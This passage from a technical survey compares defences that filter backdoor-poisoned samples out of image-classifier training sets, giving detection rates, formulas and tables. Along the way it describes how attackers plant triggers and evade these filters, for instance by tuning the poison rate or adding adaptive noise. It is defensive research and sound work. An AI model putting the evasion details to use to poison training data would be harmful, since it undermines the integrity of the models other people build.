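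The method is better at producing a clean model than a clean dataset, because the unlearning step is essential. When Li and colleagues discarded the 500 isolated images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Discarding 20% of the dataset and retraining lowered it to 11.2%, while unlearning with the 500 images lowered it to 3.0%.

The table shows the results for the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 10% of the whole set.

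| Trigger | Poisoned loss near zero after two epochs | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | Yes | 100% | 3.0% |
| Watermark | Yes | 100% | 3.8% |
| Patch and noise, clean-label | Yes | 99.8% | 0% |
| Change of image style | Yes | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| Blended noise pattern | Yes | 100% | 16.2% |
| Different trigger for each image | Yes | 100% | 18.5% |
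| Faint wave, clean-label | No | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Optimised trigger (feature collision) | No | 88.5% | 0.1% |
| Optimised trigger (latent backdoor) | No | 99.1% | 0.1% |

The three triggers that the network learned more slowly were among the easiest to remove, and the two worst results in the table came from triggers it learned quickly. Learning speed alone doesn't determine how easily a trigger can be removed, at least when there is this much poison. Li and colleagues suspect that the blended pattern is difficult because it merges with the background and resembles features of clean images.

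Anti-backdoor learning needs no clean reference data, but the defender must choose the loss floor, the share of samples to isolate and the epoch at which to isolate them. If the dataset is clean, the method still isolates and unlearns 1% of it. This lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%.

### How quickly networks learn a trigger

Other researchers have had much less success with anti-backdoor learning. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues tested it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one at a time. The average attack success rate was 81.3% with the defence and 79.2% without it. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues chose the lowest poison rates at which each attack still worked well. Anti-backdoor learning stopped the patch, watermark and blended-picture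 attacks on CIFAR-10, but five of the other attacks still succeeded at least 95% of the time. One of these was source-specific, and two used triggers that differ from image to image.

The poison rate is probably part of the reason. At a rate of 0.3%, only 150 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, so at least 350 of the 500 that the method isolates must be clean. The model also learns the trigger more slowly when the rate is low. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that the speed of this learning depends on the share of poisoned samples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model.

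*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that networks usually fit poisoned samples faster than clean ones, and that the difference grows with the poison rate and the strength of the trigger. The exception was *BadNets*, the simplest attack, where the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the backdoor eventually worked well. The suggested cause is data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that most developers apply to training images, which can disrupt a small trigger patch. Li and colleagues had turned augmentation off while isolating samples, which may be why their patch was so easy to find.

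There is also evidence that networks can learn a trigger late in training. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) reports an experiment with 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-100, 0.2% of the set. A small local trigger worked almost every time after ordinary training, but never after training with a loss that gradually reduces the network's ability to fit unusual samples. If the network had learned the trigger in the first few epochs, this gradual restriction would probably have come too late.

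Alex and colleagues found that the same trigger can make images harder or easier to learn, depending on the poison rate. CIFAR-10 images blended with random noise were substantially harder to learn than ordinary images at a low rate, and easier at a high enough rate. At some rate in between, the two should be about equally hard to learn, and an attacker who chose that rate could evade any filter that relies on the speed of learning.

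Alex and colleagues propose BaDLoss, a filter for samples with unusual learning curves, whether fast or slow. The defender adds 250 known clean images to the training set, trains for 30 epochs and records each sample's loss after every epoch, which gives a curve of up to 30 numbers per sample. A sample's suspicion score depends on the average distance from its curve to the 50 nearest clean-image curves. The defender discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores and retrains.

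Against the same seven attacks, BaDLoss cut the average success rate on CIFAR-10 to 4.0%. On GTSRB, the average was 32.7% across six attacks. Discarding so much data reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 85.1%. When Alex and colleagues planted all seven attacks at once, about 8% of the dataset was poisoned, so at least four fifths of the discarded images were clean. The average attack success rate was 8.0% with BaDLoss and 64.5% with the other defences they tested.

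A loss curve may still hide differences that other measurements show. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) used mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to follow six attacks through training. The pattern differed from one attack to the next, and loss alone did not capture it. (Later filters for text also use signals from the course of training.)

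### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues propose confusion training, which poisons the dataset a second time by adding clean images with random wrong labels. Ordinary features then no longer predict the labels.

In a dataset of road signs, for example, a clean stop sign might have the label "warning" in one training step and "speed limit" in the next, so the sign's shape and lettering don't predict its label. But none of the added images contains the attacker's yellow square, so they don't contradict the link between the square and "speed limit". A network trained this way should forget how to recognise road signs but still respond to the square.

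The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Take one batch of suspect samples with their dataset labels, and one batch of clean reference images.
3. Give each clean image a random label other than its true one.
4. Take one training step on a weighted average of the two losses, with most of the weight on the mislabelled batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, drawing new wrong labels each time.
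6. Flag every suspect sample for which the network's prediction matches the dataset label.

With a confusion factor λ, the loss in step 4 is

L = (1/λ) × suspect loss + ((λ − 1)/λ) × confusion loss

so a λ of 10 would put nine tenths of the weight on the mislabelled images. The labels have to keep changing because a network can memorise fixed ones, however wrong, and then fit the suspect dataset as well. Excluding the true label also matters. If the labels were completely random, about one in ten clean CIFAR-10 images would match by chance.

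In practice, Qi and colleagues run several rounds. After each one they drop some of the samples with the highest loss, most of which are clean, so poisoned samples make up a larger share of the remaining data and the trigger becomes easier to learn. They also use a statistical test similar to SCAn's to find the target class, and flag samples only in that class.

Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, confusion training always caught at least 94% of the poisoned samples and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. The attack success rate after retraining was always below 5%. The tests included a source-specific backdoor, and confusion training caught 100% of its poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on GTSRB. SCAn, which was designed for such backdoors, caught all of these samples on GTSRB but none on CIFAR-10, and SPECTRE did the reverse.

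Confusion training also worked on larger datasets. On the full ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images, with 1% poisoned, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison from each of three attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the clean images, for a precision of about 91%. Qi and colleagues suggest that clean samples are harder to memorise when the task is more complicated. On a malware dataset of 600,000 files, also with 1% poisoned, it caught almost all the poison but flagged 3% of the clean files, for a precision of only about 25%. Even so, the attacks never succeeded after retraining.

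The method needs clean reference data, by default 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. The images do not need labels, because the network from step 1 can supply them. With only 250 images, the false positive rate reached 21.4% for one attack, and the share of poisoned samples caught fell to 84.3% for another. The method also often failed with two of the four architectures that Qi and colleagues tried, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, probably because they are harder to train.

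Confusion training requires the trigger to remain learnable once ordinary features have become useless, even if the network learns it slowly. Qi and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that labels each triggered image as the next class, so the network must recognise the image to give the attacker's label. The filter caught 86.6% of the poison. It caught 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern. In both cases, the attack succeeded less than 8% of the time after retraining.

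### ASSET: two opposed objectives

Narcissus, a clean-label attack, is harder to detect because its trigger is computed to act like a strong natural feature of the target class. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) planted the trigger in 25 CIFAR-10 images, 0.05% of the whole set. Neither anti-backdoor learning nor confusion training caught any of them. Pan and colleagues explain that anti-backdoor learning fails because the poisoned images don't reach an unusually low loss early in training. Confusion training fails, they say, because the trigger is so entangled with the ordinary features of the class that confusing the network about one affects the other.

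The ASSET method compares the suspect dataset with a small set of clean images, called the base set. It trains a network to behave one way on the base set and the opposite way on the suspect set. Clean samples in the suspect set resemble the base set, so the two objectives roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned samples have no counterpart in the base set, so only the second objective affects them.

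The behaviour in question is how evenly the network scores the classes. Let fᵢ be the network's raw score for class *i* (before the conversion into probabilities), *k* the number of classes and f̄ the average score. The loss is the variance

V = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have a variance of 12, while four equal scores have a variance of 0. ASSET lowers this variance, *V*, on the base set and raises it on the suspect set. Neither step uses labels, but if the suspect data have them, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary classification loss instead, because this separates the samples sooner.

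Alternating between these two steps fails when poison is rare, because nearly every batch from the suspect set is clean. With 25 poisoned images in 50,000, only about one in 20 batches of 100 images would contain a poisoned one. It also fails when an attack takes many epochs to work, because a large network has time to memorise which set each image belongs to, and clean suspects then look just like poisoned ones.

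Pan and colleagues therefore put a second pair of opposed objectives inside the first, to pick out the most suspicious samples in each batch. One iteration looks like this:

1. Lower *V* on a batch from the base set.
2. Take a batch from the suspect set, and run both batches through a network trained on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
3. Train a very small second network on those outputs to answer 0 for base images and 1 for suspect images.
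4. Keep the suspect images that get the most confident 1s. Clean images appear on both sides, so their answers should be less certain.
5. Raise the loss of the main network on the selected images only.

The small network has a single hidden layer of 128 units, which makes it less likely to memorise individual images. After the last iteration, the defender computes the loss on every suspect sample and sets aside the half with the highest losses. The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate, but assumes that less than half of the dataset is poisoned. The defender then fits a normal curve to the lower half to model clean losses, and discards any sample that is extremely unlikely under that curve.

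Pan and colleagues support the approach with Le Cam's bound, a result from statistics. It implies that if poisoned images never occur naturally, some detector can separate them from clean images without error. This is of limited help because it doesn't show how to find that detector from a finite base set.

The table shows the share of poisoned samples caught in their CIFAR-10 tests. They tested anti-backdoor learning as a filter, using only the step that isolates low-loss samples.

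| Attack | Poison rate, whole set | Anti-backdoor learning | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 5% | 85.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Blended pattern | 5% | 93.4% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Warped image | 10% | 28.1% | 95.8% | 90.7% |
| Sample-specific trigger | 1% | 55.2% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Label-consistent, clean-label | 1% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Sleeper Agent, clean-label | 1% | 73.4% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
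| Narcissus, clean-label | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 92.0% |
| *Average share of clean images flagged* | | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| *Average attack success after retraining* | | 59.6% | 19.9% | 2.7% |

ASSET caught a larger share of poison than confusion training on average only because of the Narcissus attack. Without Narcissus, confusion training averaged 97.5% and ASSET 96.4%. ASSET flagged fewer clean images, except in the test with warped images, where it flagged 8.1%. It also did better on the blended pattern. Confusion training missed about 2% of those 2,500 images, which was enough for the attack to work 31% of the time after retraining.

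ASSET is also less sensitive to the poison rate. Pan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 25 to 25,000 for the patch and the blended pattern, and ASSET never left more than 17 in the dataset. Confusion training removed no poisoned images when half of the images were poisoned, and Pan and colleagues suggest that its fixed settings suit only low poison rates.

In these tests, ASSET used 1,000 clean images from the CIFAR-10 test set. Pan and colleagues consider it an advantage that these images need no labels and say that confusion training requires labels, but Qi and colleagues had already removed that requirement. Both methods need clean images that resemble the suspect data, and a defender may have to pick these out of the suspect dataset itself.

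### Self-supervised and transfer learning

A more important advantage is not needing labels for the suspect data. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns representations from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The developer then trains only the last layer on a small labelled dataset. Confusion training can't filter the unlabelled images because it needs labels to compare with the network's predictions.

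Pan and colleagues planted three kinds of trigger in unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, poisoning 0.5% or 1% of the whole set. ASSET caught 95.0% of the poison on average and flagged 0.5% of the clean images. Beatrix, the best of the older methods, caught 25.7%, and isolating low-loss samples caught 10.7%. The last result is consistent with earlier research, cited by Alex and colleagues, which found that poisoned and clean samples behave much more alike during one common form of self-supervised training. Only one of the three attacks really worked, with a success rate of 81.4%. Removing the samples that ASSET flagged cut that rate to 2.5%.

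Transfer learning starts from a network already trained on another dataset and fine-tunes either the whole network or just its last layer. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, testing four attacks. Such a network begins with useful features for every image, and they found that the representations of poisoned and clean samples overlapped more than after training from scratch. ASSET caught 97.2% of the poisoned samples on average, compared with 70.4% for SPECTRE, 63.8% for confusion training and 54.7% for low loss. Confusion training flagged nothing in one of the two tests that trained only the last layer. After ASSET filtered the data and the networks were retrained, the attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time on average and 16.2% at worst.

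An attacker who knows everything about ASSET can weaken it. Pan and colleagues gave the attacker the base set, the suspect dataset and the design of every network, and let it add noise to each poisoned image to lower the loss ASSET would assign. On CIFAR-10, the share of poisoned images that ASSET caught fell to 60.6% for the patch attack and 36.0% for Narcissus. The noise also damaged some triggers, so only the patch attack still succeeded more than half the time after filtering, at 58.3%.

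Adding an unlearning step like the one in anti-backdoor learning reduced the success rate of each of these attacks to below 4%. But this step works well only if most of the flagged samples are poisoned. For the label-consistent attack, ASSET had flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and unlearning them reduced the model's accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%. When the attacker didn't know which network designs the defender used, ASSET caught at least 83% of the poisoned samples from every attack, though in one case it also flagged 47% of the clean images.

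## Perturbation tests on the training set, 2022 to 2025

Confusion training and ASSET each train a special network to expose poison. A simpler approach is to train a network in the ordinary way, disturb each training sample and measure how the network's response changes, as SentiNet and STRIP do with inputs at run time. Some of these methods flag a sample if its prediction stays the same under the disturbance, while others flag it if its representation changes too much. Both criteria can work, because the response to a poisoned sample depends on whether the disturbance leaves the trigger intact or breaks it.

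### The same trigger under blending and rotation

Suppose an attacker puts a white square, three pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship and labels the photograph "aeroplane". The other poisoned images have the same square in the same corner. The defender trains a network on the dataset without shifting or rotating the images, so the square appears only in that corner during training.

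The defender first blends the photograph equally with a picture of a horse. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the square has the value 1, the sea around it 0.3 and the same corner of the horse picture 0.4. After blending, the square has the value 0.7 and its surroundings 0.35. The square is fainter, but it keeps its shape and position and is still twice as bright as the pixels around it. The ship is now overlaid with a horse, which makes it harder to recognise. The network still classifies the image as "aeroplane", whereas its prediction for a clean photograph blended the same way would probably change or become less certain.

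Next, the defender rotates the original poisoned photograph clockwise by 90 degrees. The square moves to the bottom left, where it never appeared in training, so the trigger stops working and the network responds to the ship. If representations had only two numbers, triggered images might gather around (10, 0) and ships around (0, 6). If the rotated photograph landed at (1, 5), the squared distance between its old and new representations would be 9² + 5² = 106, compared with only 2 for a clean ship that moved from (0, 6) to the same point.

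Blending identifies the poisoned photograph because its prediction changes too little, and rotation identifies it because its representation changes too much. Pal and colleagues ran tests of both kinds on poisoned training sets, along with a third that multiplies the pixel values. The table shows the tests' AUROCs on CIFAR-10, at a reported poison rate of 10% of the whole set.

| Trigger | Blending (STRIP), stable is suspicious | Rotation and shifting, sensitive is suspicious | Multiplying pixels, stable is suspicious |
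|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Blended picture | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Label-consistent, clean-label | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Warped image | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Change of image style | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the method ranks clean samples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Rotation does this when the trigger is warping, and multiplying pixels does it when the trigger is a change of style. A filter that uses the wrong direction would discard mostly clean data and leave the poison in place, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which direction is right.

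The figures also vary widely between papers. STRIP's AUROC for a blended picture on CIFAR-10 is almost 1 here but 0.45 in *IBD-PSC*, which tested it on new images instead of training images. Trigger strength and how the network was trained probably matter too.

### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value in an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and replace any result above 1 with 1. Let C(x) be the class the network predicts for image *x*, and let S be the set of multipliers. The score is the share of the brightened images that keep the original prediction:

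SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σₙ 1[C(n·x) = C(x)]

The term after the sum is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. An image that keeps its prediction at four of the five multipliers scores 0.8, and a high score is suspicious. SCALE-UP is a run-time detector for customers who see only the predicted label, but a defender can apply it unchanged to training images.

Against six attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of 0.928 without any clean data, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. Most of the difference came from triggers that cover the whole image. For warped images, SCALE-UP scored 0.918 and STRIP 0.475. A defender with clean images from each class can correct for classes whose images are naturally stable, but doing this with 100 images per class raised SCALE-UP's average only to 0.933.

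Guo and colleagues prove for a simplified model that a triggered image keeps its predicted label when its pixel values are multiplied, but only as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks use far fewer poisoned samples, so the proof gives little assurance that the result holds for them. The method also requires the network to have learned the trigger thoroughly, and they warn that it may fail if the attack success rate is low. It can also fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, probably because networks fit the clean images so closely that predictions for those images also stay the same under multiplication.

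The limit on pixel values causes other errors. A background pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.9 when multiplied by 3 and reaches the limit of 1 when multiplied by 5, so a white trigger on that background disappears. A pixel of 0.05 in a dark object reaches only 0.55 at the highest multiplier, so a clean photograph of that object can keep its shape and predicted class. Pal and colleagues found errors of both kinds. With a threshold of 0.5, multiplying pixels caught 56.9% of the training images poisoned with a patch and flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. When the trigger was a blended picture, it caught 12.7% of the poisoned images and flagged 18.3% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

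SCALE-UP wrongly flags clean images more often when they belong to the target class. *IBD-PSC* reports that, across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it flagged 54% to 94% of clean target-class images but only 19% to 29% of other clean images. This is possibly because a backdoored network assigns many washed-out images to the target class, so images already in that class keep their label when washed out. A filter with this error rate would discard most of the clean images in that class.

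### Protecting the trigger with a mask

Pal and colleagues built their own filter by repairing this method for training sets. They subtract a small constant τ from every pixel, which gives a bright trigger more room before it reaches the limit, and apply a mask *m* that should keep only the effective part of the trigger. The masked image is

xᵐ = (x − τ) ⊙ m

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. They then multiply xᵐ by each whole number from 2 to 12. The score gains 1 each time the prediction matches that for the original image and loses 1 each time it doesn't, and the average is the final score. The filter flags any sample with an average above zero, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold.

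The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the filter has to find the mask and the poisoned samples together. It alternates between two steps:

1. Score every sample with the current mask and mark the suspicious ones.
2. Find a new mask, as small as possible, with which the brightened suspects still produce nearly the same output probabilities as the original images.

The same mask applies to every image. If it leaves the trigger visible, a poisoned image should keep its prediction, while a clean image loses the object that determined its class.

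This raised the average AUROC across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.656 to 0.894, without clean reference data. The AUROC was only 0.575 against the attack that changes the image's style. Changing the style affects each photograph differently, so the mask may have no single area to isolate.

### Disturbing the network instead of the image

Pixel values have a maximum, but a network's parameters don't. The method in *IBD-PSC* therefore leaves the image unchanged and amplifies parts of the network. It uses batch normalisation layers, which many image classifiers contain. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, such a layer turns an activation *a* into

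b = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and γ and β are learned parameters. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in several of these layers:

1. Amplify the last layer, then the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a set of clean images. Let *k* be the number of amplified layers at that point.
2. Make five copies of the original network, amplifying the last *k* layers in the first copy, the last *k* + 1 in the second, and so on up to *k* + 4.
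3. Run each suspect image through all five copies and average the probability they give to *y*, the class predicted by the original network.
4. Flag the image if this average is above 0.9.

If Fⱼ(x)ᵧ is the probability that copy *j* gives to class *y*, the score is

PSC(x) = (1/5) Σⱼ Fⱼ(x)ᵧ

The clean images in step 1 are the method's only reference data. It uses 100 by default, and changing that number made little difference for most attacks.

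On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC had an average AUROC of 0.992 against seven attacks, compared with 0.663 for STRIP. It scored 0.986 against Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack, while SCALE-UP scored 0.614. Guo and colleagues had reported 0.971 for SCALE-UP on a source-specific backdoor, so its performance on such attacks remains uncertain.

According to the theory behind IBD-PSC, amplification lengthens the activation vector, and beyond some length a backdoored network assigns every image to the target class. Poisoned images would then keep the attacker's label, while clean images from other classes would lose theirs. Clean images in the target class would also keep their label, so the method would flag them. In the experiments, most of them instead moved to another class, often a difficult one such as "cat", which *IBD-PSC* describes as unexpected. The exception was the warped-image attack,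 where the method flagged 69.2% of the clean images in the target class.

In its three tests as a filter, IBD-PSC flagged all the poisoned images and 6.6% to 8.1% of the clean ones. It discarded 7,985 images in the patch test. If 10% of the training set was poisoned, as in the other main experiments, about 63% of the discarded images were poisoned. The attack success rate after retraining was 0.9% in one test, although the paper's main text reports rates below 0.5% for all three. On networks without a backdoor, the false positive rate was 2% to 3% for CIFAR-10, about 6% for GTSRB and less than 0.4% for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

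*PSBD* (2024) disturbs the network by dropout, which switches off a random share of its units. The network's predictions for clean images tend to shift to another class under dropout, while those for poisoned images often stay the same. Some clean predictions don't change either, although the network becomes much less confident in them, so PSBD measures confidence instead of counting changed labels. Let *c* be the class predicted without dropout, P_c(x) its probability, and P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x) its probability in the *i*-th of *k* runs with dropout. The score is

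PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x)

If the probability falls from 0.98 to an average of 0.95, the score is 0.03, which is suspicious. If it falls to 0.55, the score is 0.43, as expected for a clean image.

PSBD's weak point is its dependence on the dropout rate. If the rate is too low, clean predictions barely change, and if it is too high, even a strong trigger may stop working. The best rate is hard to find without knowing the attack, so PSBD includes a procedure for choosing it.

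### Moving the trigger

Chen, Wu and Wang measure the opposite response. In *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), they rotate and shift each training image and record how far its representation moves. If *f* is the part of the network that produces the representation and τ is now the transformation, the score is

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

Chen, Wu and Wang call their measure feature consistency towards transformations (FCT), although a high score means the features are inconsistent. They argue that a backdoored network overfits to the trigger because the trigger varies much less from image to image than the objects do. When a transformation breaks the trigger, poisoned samples leave their shared cluster and move towards their original classes.

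A comparison of 36 pairs of transformations supports this explanation. Nearly all identified poisoned samples accurately, but flipping the image twice, which restores the original, failed. Erasing a random rectangle as the second step worked less well, probably because the rectangle often missed the trigger.

The idea has an earlier source in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), which found that a backdoor may stop working if the trigger's location or appearance differs between training and use. It proposed flipping or resizing incoming images as a defence.

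FCT needs no clean reference data. By default, it treats the 5% of samples with the highest scores as poisoned, the 20% with the lowest as clean and the rest as uncertain, so it does not try to find every poisoned sample. In these experiments, a 10% attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned 4,500 images, and the suspicious group of 2,500 could contain only a little over half of them. Chen, Wu and Wang therefore don't simply discard this group and retrain. One of their defences alternates between unlearning it and relearning the clean group. Across seven attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 0.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average across four attacks fell from 99.8% to 0.1%.

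These results don't always depend on accurate detection. With a larger network, ResNet-50, only 9% of the images in the suspicious group were poisoned. That matches the rate in the whole training set (4,500 of 50,000), so choosing at random would have done as well. Unlearning and relearning still reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, probably helped by the accuracy of the group labelled clean. Chen, Wu and Wang suggest that detection was poor because squared distance works badly for representations with very many dimensions. ResNet-50 representations have 2,048, compared with 512 for the ResNet-18 in the main experiments.

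Clean-label poison is harder to detect this way. If a poisoned image of a ship is labelled "ship", breaking the trigger moves it from the poisoned cluster to the ordinary ships, which may be close by. To increase that distance, Chen, Wu and Wang briefly trained the network to push the centres of all classes apart. This made the poisoned images separable in both of their clean-label attacks. However, Pal and colleagues' AUROC of 0.54 was for one of these attacks, so the separation may depend on the details of training.

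*REFINE* (2025) tested defences that transform images before a backdoored model classifies them. Stronger transformations reduced the attack success rate but also shifted the representations of clean images. For FCT, a stronger transformation may therefore break more triggers but also raise the scores of clean samples.

An attacker can also make the trigger survive the transformation by transforming the poisoned images before planting them. This weakens ShrinkPad, a run-time detector that shrinks an image and adds a border. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.951 for an ordinary patch to 0.631 for a patch trained to tolerate changes in position and appearance. SCALE-UP, which leaves the trigger in place, scored 0.971 for the ordinary patch and 0.969 for the trained one.

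### Comparing an image with denoised copies

*UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) looks for triggers that denoising removes from an image. It makes two denoised copies of each training image. One replaces every pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, and the other replaces every pixel with the median of the nearby pixels. For example, if a white pixel of value 1 has eight neighbours of 0.3, the median of the nine values is 0.3, so a one-pixel trigger vanishes. A larger patch may lose only its corners.

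Let *v* be the network's output probabilities for the original image, and v₁ and v₂ those for the two copies. The score is

s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives one class all the probability for the original and another class all of it for both copies, the score is 4, the maximum. The filter discards a chosen share of the samples with the highest scores. It needs no clean data, but the defender has to choose the share.

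When the filter discarded 30% of CIFAR-10, it removed an average of 97.8% of the poisoned samples in four dirty-label attacks. After retraining, attack success rates were between 0.2% and 3.1%. Zhao and Lao also planted 400 clean-label samples in the full ImageNet training set, about 0.04% of the data. Discarding 4% of the images removed 83.5% of the poisoned samples and reduced the attack success rate from 48% to zero, while accuracy barely changed. ImageNet has more than a million images, so fewer than one in 100 of those discarded were poisoned.

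Denoising can change the network's response to a trigger without erasing the trigger. When Zhao and Lao trained new networks on denoised images containing a patch, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. Enough of the patch remained for a new network to learn, even though denoising had changed it enough for the filter to detect the difference. This is consistent with the rotation example, where the square is still visible but no longer matches what the network has learned.

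The filter did poorly on a faint wave pattern in GTSRB. When it discarded 10%, 20% and 30% of the samples, it caught 9%, 25% and 40% of the poison, only slightly better than random selection overall. A smooth wave probably changes less under denoising than a sharp-edged patch. With 30% discarded, the attack success rate still fell from 51.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.5%. Zhao and Lao don't report the effect of discarding 30% at random, so it is hard to credit the filter with the lower attack success rate.

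### Finding the smallest part that preserves the output

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, replace as much of each image as possible without changing the network's output. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, assigns each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with a random colour. If *m* is the mask and δ the random colour, the altered image is

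x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

and the method searches for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m)

The first term keeps the network's output close to the original. The second sums the mask values, so it favours a small mask. The third, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring values. α and β set the weights. The random colour changes at every step of the search. If removed pixels were not replaced with this colour, a black pixel that matters would look the same as a removed one.

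The suspicion score is ‖m‖₁, the size of the final mask, and a small mask is suspicious. This is another test in which poisoned samples are stable, since the prediction stays the same when almost everything outside the region kept by the mask is removed. The method searches for the most extensive disturbance that leaves the prediction unchanged, while STRIP's blending applies disturbances at random.

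Even triggers that cover the whole image produced small masks. To check that these masks contained working triggers, Huang and colleagues took eight of these whole-image triggers, kept only the part inside each mask and restored the original pixels elsewhere. The reduced triggers covered about 40% of the image, and networks trained on them learned the backdoors about as well as with the full triggers, so a network apparently doesn't need the whole pattern to connect it with a label.

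The average AUROC on training sets was 96.45% across 12 attacks, three datasets and six network designs, with 5% of the data poisoned. Scoring a training set requires no clean reference data. The defender can set a threshold from the distribution of mask sizes, for instance by flagging samples whose masks are far smaller than the median. Huang and colleagues use a small clean set only for run-time detection.

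*IBD-PSC* later reported that Cognitive Distillation caught only 30.3% of images poisoned by warping and 40.3% of those whose trigger is a spatial transformation, while flagging about 12% of clean images in both cases. Huang and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 95.7% for warping. The later test used a version of the warping attack that also trains the network on correctly labelled images with different warps, so the network responds only to the exact trigger. A small part of the image may not be enough to identify that warp.

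Some clean images also have small masks because the network relies on an easy natural clue. Huang and colleagues applied the method to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and examined the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for each of 40 attributes. For gender, blond hair and heavy make-up were unusually common in this group. These correlations come from bias in the dataset rather than from an attacker. Discarding such images as poison would remove images of particular kinds of people from the training data.

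### Transferring a cluster's features

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) applies a test like SentiNet's region pasting to representations. The method, CCA-UD, divides each class into clusters by looking for dense groups of points. It then adds the typical features of each cluster to the representations of benign samples and measures

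misclassification rate = benign samples that move to the cluster's class / benign samples tested

A high rate suggests that the cluster contains a trigger. Unlike activation clustering, this test doesn't assume that the poisoned cluster is the smaller one, but it needs benign samples to add the features to.

The table compares CCA-UD with three earlier filters on a clean-label attack that uses a trigger three pixels wide and three high.

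| Poison rate, target class | Caught by activation clustering | Caught by SCAn | Caught by Beatrix | Caught by CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 0% | 75.8% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| 13.4% | 0% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| 25.8% | 92.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| 45.0% | 0% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| *Clean samples flagged, all rates tested* | 0% to 1.1% | 0% | 3.2% to 6.9% | 5.0% to 5.1% |

CCA-UD had a large advantage over SCAn only at the lowest poison rate. At higher rates, SCAn caught nearly as many poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones, whereas CCA-UD flagged about 5% of clean samples at every rate. If CCA-UD's false positive rate within the target class was also 5%, about four in ten of the samples it flagged in that class at a poison rate of 6.9% would have been clean.

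## When poisoned and clean samples do not separate

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE can only find poisoned samples that lie apart from clean ones in representation space. Filters that track the loss or perturb the image do not measure this separation, but most of them depend on a related condition, that the trigger is easier to learn than the ordinary features of a class. Neither condition always holds. Since 2022, some attacks have used poisoned samples that largely lose this separation but keep most of their effect on the model.

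### Two explanations of latent separation

One explanation, given in *TED-LaST* (2025), which introduces a defence, is that a backdoored model often learns such a strong signal for the trigger that it overshadows the other features in representation space. Tran and colleagues' argument about amplification is of this kind. The other explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. Because the trigger predicts the label by itself, the model doesn't need the rest of a poisoned image and processes that image differently from a clean one.

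The two accounts differ on how the network processes a stop sign with a yellow square. In the first, the network still detects the octagon, but the square produces a much larger signal. In the second, the network bases its answer on the square alone.

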